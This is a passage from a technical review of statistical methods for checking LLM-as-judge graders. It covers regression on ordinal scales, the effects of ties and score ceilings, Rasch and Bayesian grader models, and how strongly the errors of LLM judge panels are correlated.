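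The constant ratio is doubtful for Tiwari's two judges. On mathematics, Llama's marks had a correlation of 0.03 with the human marks, and Qwen's had 0.51. On following instructions, the correlations were 0.46 for Llama and 0.15 for Qwen. Each category has only 60 answers, so these figures are imprecise, but differences this large suggest that the two judges are weak in different categories.

Errors are also correlated across items. In Zhu's experiment, where a judge checked short science answers against ten-point checklists, three of the 13 questions accounted for 46 of the 85 errors. Fourteen answers to one question therefore provide less information than 14 answers to different questions, and confidence intervals that ignore this will be too narrow. Zhu accounted for this by resampling whole questions.

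Grading in batches can also link items, because an abstract's score may depend on the others in its batch. Liu and colleagues sent ten abstracts in each request, which lowered the models' scores and brought them closer to the humans'. Shuffling the batches changed the average scores only slightly, but giving every judge the same batches could still introduce errors that the judges share. Shuffling the items separately for each judge would be safer.

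Graders are not independent when several of them misread the same answer in the same way, and panel experiments can test whether this happens. Using the same prompt for every judge may contribute, if a badly worded instruction misleads them all.

### How the choice of items affects the scatter

Zhu's main result is about statistics that seem to describe a judge but largely describe the answers it graded. One of them, KR-20, measures internal consistency, or how far answers that earn one checklist point also tend to earn the others. With *K* points on the checklist,

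KR-20 = *K*/(*K* − 1) × (1 − sum of the points' variances / variance of the totals).

If the points were unrelated, the two variances in the fraction would be equal and the coefficient would be 0. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, was wrong about 4.72% of the points, and its verdicts gave a KR-20 of 0.522. The true verdicts, which a perfect grader would give, had a KR-20 of 0.523, so the coefficient does not measure the judge's reliability here.

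The close match is partly a coincidence. When Zhu added random errors to the true verdicts at the judge's own error rates, KR-20 fell to 0.47 on average. The judge's actual errors tended to occur together in the same answers, which made its verdicts look more consistent and raised KR-20 again. The choice of answers had a much larger effect. In Zhu's simulations with a fixed error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. A judge with 20% errors on a varied set of answers got 0.457, about the same as the 0.451 for a judge with 10% errors on a less varied set.

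The study also reports the Livingston–Lewis estimate, which is supposed to give the accuracy of pass-or-fail decisions without labels. At a pass mark of five, the judge's decisions were right 93% of the time, but the estimate was 81% for the judge and 78% for the error-free verdicts. The estimate treats the ten checklist points as a random sample from a longer list, so it counts sampling variation as error.

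A residual plot can be misread in a similar way, because each grader's band includes part of the other graders' errors. In a panel of three, a grader that made no errors would still have a band 63% as wide as each of the other two graders' bands, if those two were equally noisy and their errors were independent.

The parallel with KR-20 isn't exact. With the correct slopes, subtracting the panel mean removes latent quality from the residuals, so the bands stay the same width even when the answers vary more in quality. Their width does change with the kind of item, though. In Zhu's data, the judge was wrong about roughly 11% of the points on its three worst questions and 3% on the other ten. A team that happened to choose questions like those three would find the judge much less precise than a team that chose questions like the other ten.

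*Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) used Bland–Altman plots to compare GPT-4o's and humans' judgments of how relevant documents were to search queries. The mean difference was larger and the limits of agreement were wider for queries with a lot of semantically similar material than for isolated ones. A single plot of all the queries would have averaged the two groups. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) plotted all its relevance grades together. The mean difference was about 0.28, with the model more lenient, and the limits of agreement were almost four grades apart. The paper suggests that the model's behaviour may vary with the difficulty of the query, but a single pooled plot can't confirm this.

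The mix of items can change the fitted slope. Suppose two judges have the same scale and quality has a variance of 1. On mathematics, judge A has an error variance of 0.9 and judge B has 0.1, and on writing these are swapped. With equal numbers of both kinds of item, the judges' total variances are equal, and reduced major axis regression gives the correct slope of 1. If 80% of the items are mathematics, A's total variance is 1.74 and B's is 1.26, so the slope of B against A is 0.85. If 80% are writing, the slope is 1.18. Two teams could therefore compare the same two judges on thousands of items each and disagree about which one has the wider scale. Fitting a separate line for each kind of item would not fix this, because the judges' noise is unequal within each kind. However, slopes that differ between kinds would be a warning.

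### Modelling grader effects directly

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, take a different approach to the same kind of data. They use a Bayesian regression in which each score depends on who graded the item and on features of the item, such as its length or the model that wrote it. The score comes from a position φ on a hidden continuous scale, which cutpoints divide into the possible marks. In the simplest version,

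φ = β₀ + β₁ × grader,

where the grader variable is +1 for the LLM judge and −1 for the human, so the difference in leniency between them is 2β₁. The chance of a mark of *j* or lower depends on how far φ lies from the *j*th cutpoint. The marks therefore need an order but not equal steps, which suits ratings better than mPBR does.

The analyst can add an interaction between the grader and the model that wrote the answer to see whether a judge favours its own answers, and one between grader and item to see whether graders disagree more about some items than others. The framework can also test whether graders are equivalent in leniency, within a margin such as −0.18 to 0.18 on the log-odds scale. Laboratories often neglect this kind of equivalence testing. Dubois and colleagues demonstrate all this on simulated data, so their examples provide no evidence about real judges.

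Like mPBR, the framework can't be used to tell which of two graders is right, because β₁ measures only the difference between them. It also needs more than one score from each grader for an item, or for a group of similar items, to separate stable item errors from noise. Its simplest form has no slope for each grader, so a judge that scores weak answers too high and strong ones too low by the same amount could have an estimated grader effect of zero. The interaction between grader and item would reveal the problem, but as a separate adjustment for every item instead of one number for the judge's scale. The simplest form also gives all graders the same cutpoints, which is a strong assumption if one judge uses the whole scale and another gives almost everything a 4 or a 5.

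## Rating scales, ceilings and relations that are not monotone

LLM judges often mark on a scale of 1 to 5. Passing–Bablok regression and mPBR use the differences between items' scores, and on such a short scale many of those differences are zero. Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, describes an extreme case from HANNA, a benchmark of stories that people rated from 1 to 5. One rater gave 62% of 431 stories the top mark for coherence, and another gave 41% the bottom mark. For the first rater, at least 38% (0.62²) of story pairs are therefore tied, because both stories have the top mark.

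### Ties in the pairwise slopes

A pair of items has a slope of zero if only the grader on the vertical axis gives both the same score, an infinite slope if only the grader on the horizontal axis does, and no slope if both do. When more than half of the usable slopes are zero, their median is zero too, and Raymaekers and Dufey's algorithm stops and returns 0. If the horizontal grader never repeats a score, this happens once the other grader puts more than 71% of the items in one category, since 0.71² is about one half. The experts' median fluency rating was 5 for 86% of the summaries, so about 74% of the pairs tie. The fitted slope against any judge with finely graded scores is therefore 0 with the experts on the vertical axis and infinite with them on the horizontal axis, however well that judge tracks fluency.

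In a larger panel, if only one judge gives two items the same score, that pair lowers the judge's slope as much as any single pair can, even if the items barely differ in quality.

When both judges use a 1-to-5 scale, the slope between two answers can take only 13 absolute values, from 0 through fractions such as 1/4 and 2/3 up to 4 and infinity. Rounding to whole marks can also hide a real difference in scale. Suppose that judge B's marks before rounding are 0.6 plus 0.8 times judge A's. If A marks five answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, B's marks are 1.4, 2.2, 3.0, 3.8 and 4.6, which round to 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The fitted slope is then exactly 1 and doesn't show that B's scale is compressed by 20%.

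Rounding can also bias the slope. *Passing Bablok bias* simulated 10,000 data sets of 100 points each and rounded them from four significant digits to two. The original 1983 procedure shifts the median by a certain number of places, and rounding reduced that number on average, which lowered the slope. The later version takes the median of the absolute slopes without shifting it, but *Requiem for Passing Bablok (for most cases)* found that rounding biases this version too, though less.

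### How a ceiling bends the line

Ties cause the most trouble when they are concentrated at one end of the scale. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), several models graded solutions to research-level mathematics problems on a scale from 1 to 10. The GPT-OSS judges used much of the range, while the Qwen3 judges usually gave scores close to 10.

Suppose judge A's score equals an answer's quality, from 1 to 10, and judge B's score is 3 points higher, capped at 10. For ten answers with qualities 1 to 10, B's scores are 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 10, 10 and 10. B's score rises in a straight line until quality reaches 7 and then stays flat, so the slope of a line fitted to all the scores depends on how many answers have a quality above 7.

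| Answers in the study | Fitted slope of B against A |
|---|---|
| Qualities 1 to 7 | 1 |
| Qualities 1 to 10 | 0.83 |
| Qualities 5 to 10 | 0.33 |

The line fitted to all ten answers is B = 3.42 + 0.83 × A, which converts a 10 from A into 11.75 on B's ten-point scale. B's actual scores start slightly below the line, rise to 0.75 above it at the bend and end 1.75 below it. An arch like this in a judge's residuals is a sign of a ceiling. In a larger panel, the other judges' bands turn up slightly at the right-hand end, because each item's residuals add up to zero.

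The residual plot also contains stripes unrelated to a ceiling. Items that receive the same mark from a judge have the same rescaled score, so their residuals equal a constant minus the panel mean and lie on a line with a slope of −1 against that mean. A judge with five possible marks produces up to five of these parallel lines, which an analyst could mistake for a downward trend.

A ceiling hides differences that a judge might otherwise report. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges scored pairs of responses, one of which people had preferred. On a 1-to-5 scale, Llama 70B scored the preferred response strictly higher in 50.1% of pairs and at least as high in 92.6%, so 42.5% of the pairs tied. It was right on 87% of the pairs that didn't tie. InternLM2.5 20B tied on 69% of pairs and was right on only 55% of the rest. Breaking ties could therefore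 help a lot with Llama's scores, but there is less reason to expect it to help with InternLM's.

The share of scores at the maximum can depend on details unrelated to quality. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) varied the numeric range and the language of evaluation. On one of the ranges, judges gave the maximum score in about a third of cases in English, 14.3% in Chinese and 38.7% in Japanese.

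Some judges avoid both ends of the scale. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared 12 LLM judges with human marks on essays from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, scored from 0 to 1,000. The judges averaged 62 points above the humans on the weakest fifth of essays and 216 below them on the strongest fifth. If the human marks define the fifths, error in those marks accounts for part of the pattern, just as it flattens a least-squares line.

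That part can be large. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the benchmark slope between two human ratings of the same essays was about 0.50, although neither rater was compressing the other's scale. The judges were compared with a target that combined two ratings and so contained less noise. If the two raters' errors are independent and equally large, a judge with a human's scale and noise would have a slope of about 0.67 against that target. Under those assumptions, a judge with a slope below 0.67 is compressing the scale, even if it matches the human figure of 0.50.

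### What ordinal scores can identify

Suppose thresholds cut a hidden continuous score into ratings, as in the framework by Dubois and colleagues. Doubling all the hidden scores and all the thresholds leaves every rating unchanged, so the ratings do not determine the judge's scale. The slope between two ordinal judges, which mPBR estimates, is therefore not identifiable without an assumption about the thresholds. Treating the marks 1 to 5 as ordinary numbers means assuming that the steps are equal and that all judges use the same ones.

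Losing the scale also makes it harder to check a reference set. Suppose a team checks its judges against human ratings, but a confident tone raises those ratings as much as it raises the judges' scores. The errors in the reference set then correlate with the error that the judges share. Sunkavalli shows that with continuous scores, two judges and two reference sets are enough to estimate this correlation if the judges share a single source of error and all the graders respond equally to quality. When every score is ordinal, no number of reference sets is enough. Sunkavalli gives two sets of parameters that fit the same observed correlations, although the error correlation is 0.30 in one and 0.80 in the other.

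The reason can be seen by drawing each grader as an arrow whose horizontal part is its response to quality and whose vertical part is its response to the shared error. The model requires all the horizontal parts to be equal, so the tips must lie on one vertical line. With continuous scores, the arrows are in the same units, and only one drawing fits the data. With ordinal scores, each arrow has its own unknown unit, so the analyst can rotate the whole drawing, which preserves the angles between the arrows, and then stretch each arrow until the tips line up again. An additional reference set adds an arrow with its own unknown unit, so the drawing can still be rotated.

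Three reference sets are enough to solve the problem if we assume they are all equally reliable, but we can't use the scores to test that assumption. Alternatively, if at least three reference sets have continuous scores, the judges' scores may be ordinal. Sunkavalli simulated six judges with five-point scales, three continuous reference sets and 4,000 items. True correlations of 0.3, 0.7 and 0.5 gave average estimates of 0.28, 0.67 and 0.48, with standard deviations of 0.08 to 0.13. In a smaller simulation with 431 items and three judges modelled on HANNA's raters, a reference set with a true correlation of 0 got an average estimate of 0.37, so a team with that little data could easily reject a sound reference set.

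Ranking AI systems from best to worst requires less than measuring slopes does. In *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) worked out when judges' scores determine the ranking, given unlimited questions and no labels. They use two conditions, constancy and monotonicity. Constancy means that a judge has the same error rates for every system it grades, or at least for every system other than itself. Monotonicity means that the better an answer is, the less often the judge gives it the lowest score.

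With two score levels, one judge that meets both conditions for all systems is enough to rank them. If judges may treat their own answers differently, the proof requires two judges and at least four systems. The true scores remain unknown, but a system with a higher pass rate is better. With three or more levels, the same conditions are not enough, no matter how many judges there are. A small example with scores from 1 to 3 shows why.

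| | Share of 1s | Share of 2s | Share of 3s | True mean if the judge is always right | True mean if the judge marks half of the 3s down to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 30% | 40% | 30% | 2.00 | 2.30 |
| System Y | 10% | 75% | 15% | 2.05 | 2.20 |

Both accounts of the judge meet the two conditions and produce exactly the same scores, but system Y is better under the first and system X under the second.

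This result uses only how often a judge gives each score to each system. Scores from several judges on the same answers contain more information, but using it generally requires assuming that the judges' errors are independent. Vossler and colleagues instead express their assumptions about error rates as Bayesian priors and check how the ranking changes with the priors. Systems with very different scores keep their order under almost any prior, but the order of systems with similar scores may depend on the prior chosen.

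### Expected scores and finer scales

A judge assigns a probability to every possible mark but outputs only one mark. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, averaged all the possible marks, weighted by their probabilities. In their illustration, the most likely mark for each of two stories is 5, but the weighted averages are 3.84 and 3.31.

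In 92 of 120 comparisons, the expected score identified the response people preferred more accurately than the most likely mark did. When Llama 3.1 8B scored one response at a time on RewardBench, using the expected score raised accuracy from 72.2% to 79.3%. Most of the improvement came from ties. On a nine-point scale, Llama's most likely marks tied on 35% of pairs, and the expected score still favoured the better response in 69% of those pairs.

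Expected scores suit pairwise slopes much better than whole marks because exact ties become rare. The ceiling remains, though, since an average of marks from 1 to 9 can't exceed 9, and it reaches 9 only if the judge is certain of that mark. Expected scores also require access to the judge's probabilities, and they help less when the judge writes out its reasoning first. For GPT-4o, reasoning reduced the standard deviation of the mark distribution from about 10% of the scale to 4%. A team without access to the probabilities can average many runs instead, as *Judging What We Cannot Solve* did with 64 runs per solution.

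Asking the judge for a finer mark is simpler but less reliable, because a judge can leave most of the available marks unused. When Wang and colleagues replaced the nine-point scale with a 99-point one, the share of pairs on which the judge's most likely marks tied rose from 17% to 20% for GPT-4o and fell from 35% to 24% for Llama.

Changing the range can also change the judgments. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had six models grade the same items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, with fractions allowed. If a judge only stretched one internal score to fit the range, the three sets of scores would match after rescaling. They matched closely for ratings of sentence similarity and toxicity, but much less closely for summaries and open-ended conversation. The judges ran at a temperature that makes their output vary, so some of the mismatch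 is variation between runs. On 150 items that 12 people also graded, the models agreed with the people most on the 0-to-5 scale and least on the 0-to-10 scale.

### Log-odds and a model close to Dufey's

Converting probabilities to log-odds removes their floor of 0 and ceiling of 1. The log-odds of a probability *p*, or logit(*p*), are the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). Suppose grader B's log-odds are always twice grader A's. When A gives probabilities of about 0.50, 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95, B gives about 0.50, 0.88, 0.98 and 0.998. These points lie on a curve that flattens towards 1, but converting both graders' probabilities to log-odds gives a straight line with a slope of 2, which mPBR could fit.

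Converting probabilities to log-odds magnifies tiny differences near 0 and 1. The step from 0.999 to 0.9999 is as large in log-odds as the step from 0.50 to 0.91, and if the software rounds a probability to exactly 1, its log-odds are infinite. The conversion straightens only one type of curve, so the analyst still has to check the residual plot.

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, use log-odds in a model that closely resembles Dufey's. Their judges choose the better of two answers, A or B, and *p* is the probability that judge *j* gives to answer A for item *i* under condition *c*:

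logit(*p*_ijc) = *a*_j *q*_i + *b*_j + δ_c + κ_jc + ε_ijc

Dufey's equation is *x*_iμ = β_μ *r*_i + α_μ + ε_iμ. The terms correspond as follows.

| Ba and colleagues | Dufey | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| logit(*p*_ijc) | *x*_iμ | Log-odds of a choice between two answers, instead of a score for one item |
| *a*_j | β_μ | Both are positive slopes, but Ba and colleagues pull theirs towards 1 |
| *q*_i | *r*_i | The panel's shared preference between two answers, instead of the true value of one sample |
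| *b*_j | α_μ | A judge's general leaning towards answer A, instead of a constant added to its scores |
| δ_c and κ_jc | None | Effects of a changed condition, such as swapping the answers' order, on the whole panel and on one judge |
| ε_ijc | ε_iμ | Normal errors with a separate noise level for each judge, instead of errors of any shape in proportion to the slope |

The condition terms are a clear advantage for LLM judges. If swapping the order of the two answers moves every judge towards the one shown first, δ_c measures that shift, whereas in mPBR the team would have to enter each combination of judge and condition as a separate grader. Ba and colleagues also state that *q*_i is the panel's consensus, not a measure of correctness.

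Separate noise levels help much less than they seem to with mPBR's main weakness, its confusion of a noisy grader with one that has a wide scale. This is because the fitting procedure minimises squared errors with equal weights and estimates the noise levels only afterwards. In the earlier panel with one noisy grader, unpenalised least squares with equal weights gives that grader a slope of 1.32, even further from the true slope of 1 than mPBR's 1.22. The pull towards 1 in Ba and colleagues' procedure would reduce this error, but would also shrink genuine differences between judges' scales.

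### Rating-scale models with thresholds

A many-facet Rasch model works with the rating categories directly. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted one to the ratings that 17 open-weight models gave to 1,600 summaries on coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance. The model describes the odds of each mark against the one below it:

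log(probability of *c* + 1 / probability of *c*) = θ_i − ρ_r − δ_d − τ_c

Here θ_i is the quality of the summary, ρ_r the severity of the rater, δ_d the severity of marking on that dimension, and τ_c the threshold between marks *c* and *c* + 1. If θ is 1.5, ρ is 0.5, δ is 0.2 and the threshold between 3 and 4 is 0.8, the right-hand side is 0, and the rater is equally likely to give a 3 or a 4. If the rater is one unit more lenient, a 4 is 2.7 times as likely as a 3.

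The thresholds need not be equally spaced, and the expected mark levels off as quality rises, so the model allows for a ceiling. But like the simplest version of Dubois and colleagues' framework, it has no separate slope for each rater and only one set of thresholds. In Dufey's terms, every β is 1, which makes the compression in the ENEM essays hard to represent.

Cong and colleagues fitted the model separately to the LLM judges and to eight human raters. The LLM panel separated the summaries more reliably than the humans did, with a coefficient of 0.948 against 0.859, but the two panels' estimates of quality correlated at only 0.372. Agreement also depended on which raters were compared, with a rank correlation of 0.688 between the three human experts and the seven largest models.

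They then asked whether the same cases are difficult for people and models. For each summary and dimension, they averaged the absolute gaps between the actual marks and the fitted model's predictions. These averages correlated at 0.145 between the two panels. Noise may partly explain this weak correlation, since each human average covers only eight gaps. The differences between dimensions are harder to attribute to noise. For consistency, 74.7% of the LLM panel's averages were above that panel's median, compared with 50.8% for the human panel. For coherence, the shares were 34.8% and 57.3%.

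One possible reason is that a summary has more than one quality. A fluent summary that misstates its source should score high on fluency and low on consistency, but the model gives it a single θ and adjusts for each dimension by an amount that is the same for every summary. Dufey's equation has the same limitation.

### When a slope has no meaning

mPBR assumes that all slopes are positive, and it can return a respectable positive slope when the assumption is false. Suppose grader A gives one point for every hundred words, while grader B rewards length up to 500 words and penalises it beyond that.

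| Length in words | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 | 700 | 800 | 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Grader B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Of the 36 pairs of answers, 20 have a slope of 1 or −1 and the other 16 have a slope closer to zero, so the median absolute slope is 1. The median intercept is 0. A laboratory would read these values as a sign that the two methods share a scale, but the correlation between the graders is exactly 0, and one gives the longest answer 9 while the other gives it 1. The residual plot shows the problem, because the mean of the two scores is 5 for every answer over 500 words, and these points form a vertical column instead of a horizontal band.

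This example is hypothetical. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations of only 0.025 to 0.114 between sentence length and seven judges' grades. Correlations this low rule out a strong linear preference for length in their data, but not a preference that reverses at some length. Grader B has such a preference, and its scores also have no correlation with length.

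Two graders' scores can also move in opposite directions even when each grader responds sensibly to every property. Let grader A's score be 0.8 × accuracy + 0.2 × style and grader B's be 0.2 × accuracy + 0.8 × style. Assume the scores are normally distributed and noise-free, so the Passing–Bablok slope is the ratio of their standard deviations.

| Items | Correlation of A and B | Fitted slope of B against A |
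|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and style vary equally and independently | 0.47 | 1 |
| Accuracy has four times the variance of style | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Style has four times the variance of accuracy | 0.55 | 1.80 |
| Equal variances, but accurate answers tend to be badly written (correlation −0.8) | −0.53 | 1 |

In the last row, answers that A scores highly tend to get low scores from B, but the fitted slope is the same as in the first row. A team should therefore check the sign of the rank correlation for every pair of graders before fitting a line. A positive sign is not enough, because in the second and third rows the correlation is positive but the slope depends more on the choice of items than on the graders.

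### Stable judges that miss changes in content

A grader's response to a property can also be nearly flat. Chen and colleagues measured this by editing sentences that make scientific claims. Some edits changed only the surface, such as the format or the order of clauses. Others made the claim go further than its evidence, for instance by removing a hedge or turning "some" into "all". Three people checked whether each edit changed what the sentence claimed, and 96 surface edits and 246 content changes were kept.

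Seven judges graded the sentences. Chen and colleagues converted the grades into verdicts, using a separate cutoff for each judge so that its verdict stayed the same after at least 90% of the surface edits. On average, verdicts changed after 31.9% of the changes in content and 5.5% of the surface edits, so some of the verdicts would have changed even if the content had not. The rate for changes in content ranged from 9.3% for Llama 4 Scout to 56.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

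The cutoff makes the judges look somewhat less responsive than they are, because a grade can fall without crossing it. Coarse grading adds to this effect. GLM-4.7 Flash used so few distinct grades that only two different cutoffs were possible, and its 16.8% may partly reflect its scale. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most responsive judge but also the least repeatable, so a team choosing by repeatability alone would have rejected it. It gave the same grade again only 41% of the time, compared with 100% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which responded to 40.8% of the changes in content.

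All seven judges noticed more often when a claim had been widened to cover more cases (38.3% on average) than when it had been made more certain (26.2%). Removing a hedge changed the verdict only 21% of the time. A panel of such judges would therefore share errors on overconfident claims.

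## Experiments on panels of LLM judges: errors made together

mPBR assumes that judges err independently. The residual plot can't reveal errors that all the judges share, so a full test needs items with labels from outside the panel. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (May 2026), Guneet Kohli used items that 100 people had each labelled.

### Nine judges, two effective votes

Kohli drew 1,000 items from each of three data sets and treated the most common human label as correct. In MNLI and SNLI, the judges had to say whether the first sentence of a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose between two explanations. The panel had nine models from seven families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Newer models have since replaced most of them.

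On MNLI, the judges' error rates ranged from 28% to 36%. Kohli scored each judge's label on each item as 1 if it was wrong and 0 if it was correct, then correlated these scores for all 36 pairs of judges. The correlations (φ) ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, with a mean of 0.391.

A standard formula from survey sampling converts this mean into a number of votes. If *k* errors each have a variance of 1 and an average correlation of φ, their mean has a variance of (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)/*k*. The mean of *n* independent errors has a variance of 1/*n*. Setting the two equal gives

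effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

Averaging the nine judges therefore reduces error about as much as averaging two independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, since five already provide 1.95 effective votes and an unlimited number would provide 1/0.391, or 2.56. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) uses the same formula and notes that it applies to raw errors only if the judges' error variances are equal. Kohli's judges nearly meet this condition because their error rates are similar. But the formula describes averages and doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

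Kohli measured that accuracy directly. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the MNLI items, and the best single judge, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%. Nine judges with the same error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were right on 290 items and wrong on 51 (5.1%). If their errors had been independent, the expected number of items that all nine got wrong would have been less than one. On 29 of those 51 items they all gave the same wrong label, so about 9% of the panel's unanimous verdicts were wrong.

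| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 |
| Effective votes of nine judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Accuracy predicted for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Effective votes of human annotators | 5.79 | 4.78 | 4.03 |

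For the human figures in the last row, Kohli drew ten labels per item from the pool of 100 instead of following individual annotators. Ten votes worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones imply a mean correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16, far below the models' 0.33 to 0.39. However, the comparison favours the humans, because their own majority defines the correct label. If 80 of the 100 people misread a sentence in the same way, they count as right and the other 20 as wrong, whereas a misreading shared only by the models still counts as an error.

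Many of the panel's unanimous failures are debatable. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 came from the third of items on which annotators disagreed most, and only five from the third on which they disagreed least. On average, 35% of the annotators had chosen the panel's answer.

### How much of this is shared difficulty

Errors can be correlated even when judges have nothing in common, because some items are harder than others. Suppose half the items are easy and half are hard, and every judge errs on 10% of the easy items and 50% of the hard ones. Their errors are independent on each item. The overall error rate is 30%. The correlation between two judges' errors is the variance of the error rate across items, 0.04, divided by 0.3 × 0.7, which gives 0.19. Nine such judges would have 3.6 effective votes, even though their errors are conditionally independent given an item's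 difficulty.

To remove this effect, Kohli grouped items by how much the human annotators disagreed and shuffled each judge's errors within the groups. The shuffling keeps the differences in difficulty between groups but breaks any other link between judges. The mean correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060. With three groups, Kohli attributes 6.8% of the 22-point accuracy shortfall on MNLI to difficulty, and with ten groups, 13.5%. Across the data sets, at least 66% of the shortfall remains unexplained.

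These figures depend on using human disagreement as the measure of difficulty. A sentence that is easy for people but hard for every model counts as shared error. If we defined difficulty as the share of models that fail, difficulty would explain nearly all of the correlation. We can't tell from the votes which definition is better. The choice matters little to a team deciding whether to trust unanimous judges, because the judges are wrong together under either definition.

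For mPBR, the direction of the errors matters more. The regression allows noisier scores on hard items, provided that every judge's noise grows in the same proportion. If the judges err in both directions around the true value, their errors remain uncorrelated. The assumption of uncorrelated errors fails when the judges err in the same direction. Kohli's zeros and ones don't record a direction, but the labels suggest one. On 26 of the 51 items that the whole panel got wrong, the judges wrongly chose "contradiction", which was the correct label for only 16.5% of all items.

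### Mixing families, changing prompts and using newer models

In Kohli's panel, choosing judges from different companies did little to make their errors more independent. The two same-family pairs had error correlations of about 0.44, while pairs from different families averaged 0.39. The three highest correlations were all between judges from different companies, and the highest was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel from 2.18 effective votes to 1.93.

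Juries made of copies of one model do even worse. Yang and colleagues tested such juries, and those built from Qwen3 models had error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 on LLMBar. For the smallest Qwen3 model, going from one vote to five raised accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. Juries that mixed model families also did worse than they would have if their members' errors were independent, but all the members used the same prompt.

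That leaves open whether a shared prompt causes some of the shared error. Kohli tried a reworded prompt and a different order of labels, which left the number of effective votes at 2.15 to 2.17. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. But Kohli changed the prompt for all nine judges at once, so the results don't show what would happen if each judge had its own prompt.

A majority vote can be less accurate than its best single judge when the judges make the same errors. In *STRIVE* (2026), a study of how well models judge plausibility, 11 judge configurations all failed on the same five of 30 items. A vote among the five weaker configurations was right 33% of the time, while the best of those five was right 47% of the time on its own.

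Newer judges still make mistakes together. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in September 2026, alongside Jev, a model that returns only probabilities over the permitted answers. On 84 of Jev's most confident wrong verdicts, the three LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time. The expected rate was 50.3%, based on how often each judge gives that answer to other items with the same criterion and correct label. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated Jev's wrong answer 94.8% of the time. The median of the judges' verdicts was never clearly better than the most accurate judge. As in Kohli's data, the labels are part of the problem, since human raters had disagreed on 62 of the 72 items that had several raters.

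### Judges agree with each other more than with people

For judges that give scores, it helps to compare agreement between judges, between people, and between a judge and a person. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* with 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Three people and five LLMs (DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4, Grok 4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B) rated every answer on three criteria. Task quality concerned requirements that a rater can check, while linguistic acceptability and hallucinations left more to the rater's judgment.

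We calculated the last two columns below from the published correlations. The fifth gives each judge's correlation with quality, assuming that judges are equally good and err independently, which is the square root of the correlation between two judges. The sixth gives a judge's correlation with the view the human raters share, which is the judge–human correlation divided by the square root of the human–human correlation.

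| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | Judge and person | Judge and quality, assuming independent errors | Judge and the humans' shared view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 0.73 | 0.61 |

On linguistic acceptability, two LLM judges agree with each other as well as two people do. From the judges' scores alone, a team would estimate each judge's correlation with quality at 0.60, but each judge's correlation with what the human ratings have in common is 0.35. By the same calculation, what the judges' scores have in common correlates with what the human ratings have in common at only 0.58. This last correlation is 0.67 for hallucinations and 0.83 for task quality.

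These last three figures are also the most that averaging more judges can achieve. On task quality, the average of two judges predicted the other raters' scores better than a single person did. On the other two criteria, Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that no number of judges would match one person. The margin is small, with a correlation of about 0.40 for an unlimited panel against 0.43 for one person on linguistic acceptability. But one person is a modest standard, since a large panel of people would reach about 0.73 if human raters' errors are independent.

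Comparing judges with the average of several people's ratings, rather than with one person's, can change the result. Averaging removes some of the noise in the human ratings, so a judge correlates better with the average than with any one person. On task quality, the judges' mean correlation rises from 0.418 with individual people to 0.519 with the average of all three. That would put the judges ahead of the people, whose correlation with each other is 0.474, but each person was compared with only one other person's ratings, which is a harder target. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) tested summaries of code and descriptions of code changes, and reports that pooled labels often make judges appear to match or surpass humans in this way.

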